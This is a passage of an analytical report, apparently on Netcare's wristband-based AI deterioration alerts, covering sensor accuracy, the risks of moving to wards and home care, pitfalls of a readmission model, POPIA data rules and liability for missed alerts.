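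The blood pressure result comes from only eight patients, and most of the study's 19 patients were sedated, on ventilators and receiving drugs to raise their blood pressure. Readings may be more accurate in ward patients. An earlier test in patients outside intensive care found average errors of about 4 mmHg, but monitoring lasted only four minutes. The Porto researchers had to calibrate the device with cuff readings at three times of day, so it might not provide blood pressure readings for much of a new patient's first day.

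They did not test breathing rate. In *Evaluation of Photoplethysmography-Based Monitoring of Respiration Rate During High-Intensity Interval Training*, 95% of the wristband's readings were within about four breaths a minute of a chest sensor's. That is respectable during hard exercise, but an error of that size could make a true rate of 20 read as 24 and add a qSOFA point.

Errors in several measurements add up when software combines them into a score. Wilson, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *The completeness, accuracy and impact on alerts, of wearable vital signs monitoring*, followed 48 COVID-19 patients in Manchester who wore sensors from other makers. They calculated 613 pairs of partial NEWS2 scores, one from the sensors and one from the nurses' measurements. The sensor score reached the alert level of 5 in 262 cases, and the nurses' measurements supported only 37 of those alerts. Nurses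 make mistakes too, especially when counting breaths, so some of the other 225 alerts may have been right. Wilson and colleagues still advise against feeding wearable data into existing alert systems.

*Reliability of an all-in-one wearable sensor for continuous vital signs monitoring* argues that a looser standard is acceptable on wards because the sensors are there to show trends over hours. This is reasonable, since a sensor that always reads five beats per minute too high still shows a rising heart rate. But the argument only holds if the software uses trends, and TCC's published network may have received a single smoothed value for each vital sign.

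Reviews consistently find that wearable monitoring detects abnormal readings that nurses' rounds miss, but it is much less clear whether patients do better. In *From perception to response*, Dong and Yang (2026) found 32 ward studies, only one of which involved a prediction model. In pooled results cited in *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, the odds of admission to intensive care were 18% lower with wearables, but the 95% interval ran from 75% lower to 167% higher. One pooled analysis found 39% fewer deaths, while others found no difference.

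### What changes outside intensive care

Even with perfect sensors, the algorithm would need new testing on wards. Fewer patients deteriorate there, so a larger share of its warnings would be false. Ward patients also get up, wash and climb stairs, which raises their heart and breathing rates. A network trained on people lying in bed has had few examples from which to learn that these increases are harmless.

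A less obvious problem is that recalculating the input scaling for ward patients could distort the estimated risk. If intensive care patients average 18 breaths a minute with a standard deviation of 4, the network receives a rate of 20 as +0.5. If the scaling were recalculated for a ward with an average of 16 and a standard deviation of 2, the network would receive the same rate as +2, and the estimated risk would jump. Keeping the intensive care scaling avoids the jump, but the network's weights may still be wrong for healthier patients.

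Without wristbands, the data would also be too sparse. The algorithm filters out false values by taking the median of the readings over two hours. Ward nurses come only every four to six hours, so each median would be based on at most one reading, and a false reading would enter the network unfiltered.

Checking false alarms could take as much nursing time as wristbands save. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026) puts a manual set of vital signs at about five minutes of a nurse's time. On a 30-bed ward with five rounds a day, that adds up to 12.5 hours of work daily. If wristbands replaced every round and each false alarm also took five minutes to check, five false alarms per patient per day would use up the whole saving. In practice the limit would be lower, because nurses would probably have to keep measuring blood pressure with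 a cuff. The Charité's sepsis model produced more than three false alarms per patient per day, so reaching this limit is plausible.

Patients at home would have no nurse on hand and could not see their own readings, because the hospital wristband has no screen, so someone at Netcare would have to phone them or send an ambulance. Mathew has also spoken of offering consumer-grade wearables outside hospital, which could be even less accurate. It would make sense to start with a staffed control room and a small group of high-risk patients, such as those who have recently left intensive care.

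### Why a readmission model needs its own evidence

A network that predicts a qSOFA score of 2 within ten hours cannot predict another outcome without being adapted. Kidney failure shows up mainly in urine output and in blood creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys normally remove, so four vital signs are unlikely to be enough to predict it. Doctors decide when to start ventilation, and some units start earlier than others.

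Readmission to intensive care looks easier because every return appears in the hospital's records, but the developers would have to decide which returns count. A planned return after a second operation does not indicate a mistake. Timing also matters, because a return within 48 hours suggests that the patient left too early or that the ward missed something, while a return after three weeks may have a new cause that nobody could have predicted at discharge.

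Deaths cause a worse problem, because a patient who dies on the ward without going back to intensive care counts as "not readmitted", the same as one who recovers. The developers should count unexpected deaths together with readmissions, and analyse separately the patients who had agreed with their doctors not to return to intensive care. If the model also covers patients at home, Netcare would need a way to learn about admissions to hospitals it doesn't own.

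Doctors' decisions would also distort the data, because the records don't show whether patients kept in hospital would have returned if discharged. Suppose 100 patients are ready for discharge apart from their fast breathing. Doctors keep 80 and discharge the 20 whose breathing has a harmless explanation, and one of those 20 returns. Doctors also discharge 100 patients who breathe normally, and five return. The readmission rate is 5% in both groups, so a model trained on these records would give fast breathing no weight. If doctors then trusted the model and discharged the other 80 too, many might return.

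The problem continues once the model is in use. If doctors keep high-risk patients for an extra day and this prevents readmissions, later records will make those patients look low-risk. A model retrained on those records would learn to stop flagging patients like them.

Netcare should at least have enough patients to test a readmission model. If 5% of patients return, 2,000 discharges would give the usual minimum of 100 events, and a group of Netcare's size should reach that within months. A readmission model also has a practical advantage over continuous alerts because it needs only one estimate per discharge, made when a doctor is deciding whether to keep the patient longer or ask the ward for closer observation.

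### Patient data and the German partner

Netcare promised in 2025 that no personal data leaves its systems. It could still share anonymised records, like those that TCC helped to analyse for the published study, without breaking that promise.

The Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013 (POPIA) has stricter rules for health information than for most other personal data. It does not cover data that nobody could reasonably link back to a person, but this is hard to guarantee with detailed medical records. The Health Professions Council of South Africa (HPCSA), which registers doctors, warns in its AI guidance that algorithms can identify someone from "as few as three data points", according to *AI scribing in healthcare* (Hitzeroth, 2026). A hospital, an exact admission time and an age might be enough to identify a patient, though three heart rates are unlikely to be.

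If Netcare wanted to send identifiable records to TCC, perhaps to investigate missed cases, it would have to meet one of POPIA's conditions for transfers abroad. The most practical one requires the recipient to be bound by laws or a contract with protections similar to POPIA's. TCC is subject to EU data protection law, so it should be able to meet this condition. If TCC processed the records on Netcare's behalf, they would also need a written contract on security, and Netcare would remain responsible for the data.

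The wristband data go outside Netcare to Corsano's cloud in what TechCentral calls anonymised form. Netcare then uses a device number to match the data to the patient, so they are coded rather than truly anonymous, and POPIA probably applies.

POPIA generally requires organisations to tell people why they are collecting their data and whether they intend to send it abroad. Netcare's two releases on the algorithm do not explain how patients find out about it, though its admission forms may. The Act also lets hospitals use health data without consent where treatment requires it, so Hitzeroth, who advises doctors at the indemnity organisation Medical Protection, is too strict in writing that POPIA allows processing only with consent. Netcare can probably rely on this treatment provision to run the algorithm for a patient's care. Using the same records to improve a product that TCC sells is a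 different purpose and would need its own justification.

Under the HPCSA's guidance, patients who decline AI "may not be disadvantaged or refused access to health services". Patients on general wards can decline by refusing a wristband. If the algorithm runs by default in intensive care, sedated patients can't refuse it, so Netcare would need a way to ask their families and to switch it off for individual patients.

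### Who answers for a missed or ignored alert

The HPCSA's guidance, Booklet 20, applies to all practitioners who use AI tools, according to the HPCSA's *Updated Ethical Guidelines* (2025). Under the main rules, as summarised in the law firm Bowmans' *South Africa* (2025), practitioners make the final decision, remain accountable, and may use only AI that has been validated for reliability and cultural appropriateness. Netcare's doctors may find it hard to check that the algorithm meets this standard, because so little evidence about it is public. Many of the people who would see an alert first are nurses, whom the guidance does not cover because they register with a separate council.

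If an injured patient sued, a court would ask what a reasonable practitioner in the same field would have done. Donnelly (2022), in *First Do No Harm*, argues that a doctor could be liable for failing to apply their own mind to the software's output. On this view, doctors could not defend a decision merely by showing that they followed the algorithm, nor would they be at fault merely for disagreeing with it. A doctor who examined the patient after an alert and recorded a reason for waiting would be in a fairly strong position, especially if most alerts are false. A doctor who dismissed the alert without checking the patient would not, and the software's log could show exactly when that happened. Medical Protection takes a similar line in *AI* (Hitzeroth, 2026), urging hospitals to make clear that clinicians need not defer to AI when they disagree with it. Although the organisation's business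 is defending doctors, this advice is sensible for patients too.

Liability is harder to assign when the algorithm gives no warning. If the patient was visibly getting worse, the staff should have noticed anyway. Donnelly found no South African case involving a hidden flaw that no doctor could have anticipated, and a patient harmed by such a flaw might receive no compensation. Medical Protection would not normally cover a failure of the software itself.

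The Consumer Protection Act offers another route because it attempts to make everyone in a product's supply chain liable for harm from defects, even without negligence. Donnelly points out that foreign developers are difficult to sue in South Africa. If licensed as the distributor, Netcare would be a local company in the supply chain. A supplier can argue that it could not reasonably have known of the defect, but this would be hard for Netcare if its own records showed that the algorithm had missed deteriorating patients. Donnelly also suggests that SAHPRA's approval might give suppliers a complete defence. That argument looks weak for a distributor's licence, which SAHPRA can grant without evaluating the algorithm.

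Responsibility for responding to warnings becomes less clear as patients move further from intensive care, where a nurse is a few metres away. If a patient's wristband sends a warning from home at three in the morning, no one may be on duty to read it, although the patient will reasonably assume that someone is. Before Netcare starts monitoring people at home, it should decide who receives each warning, how quickly they must respond and who takes over if they don't.
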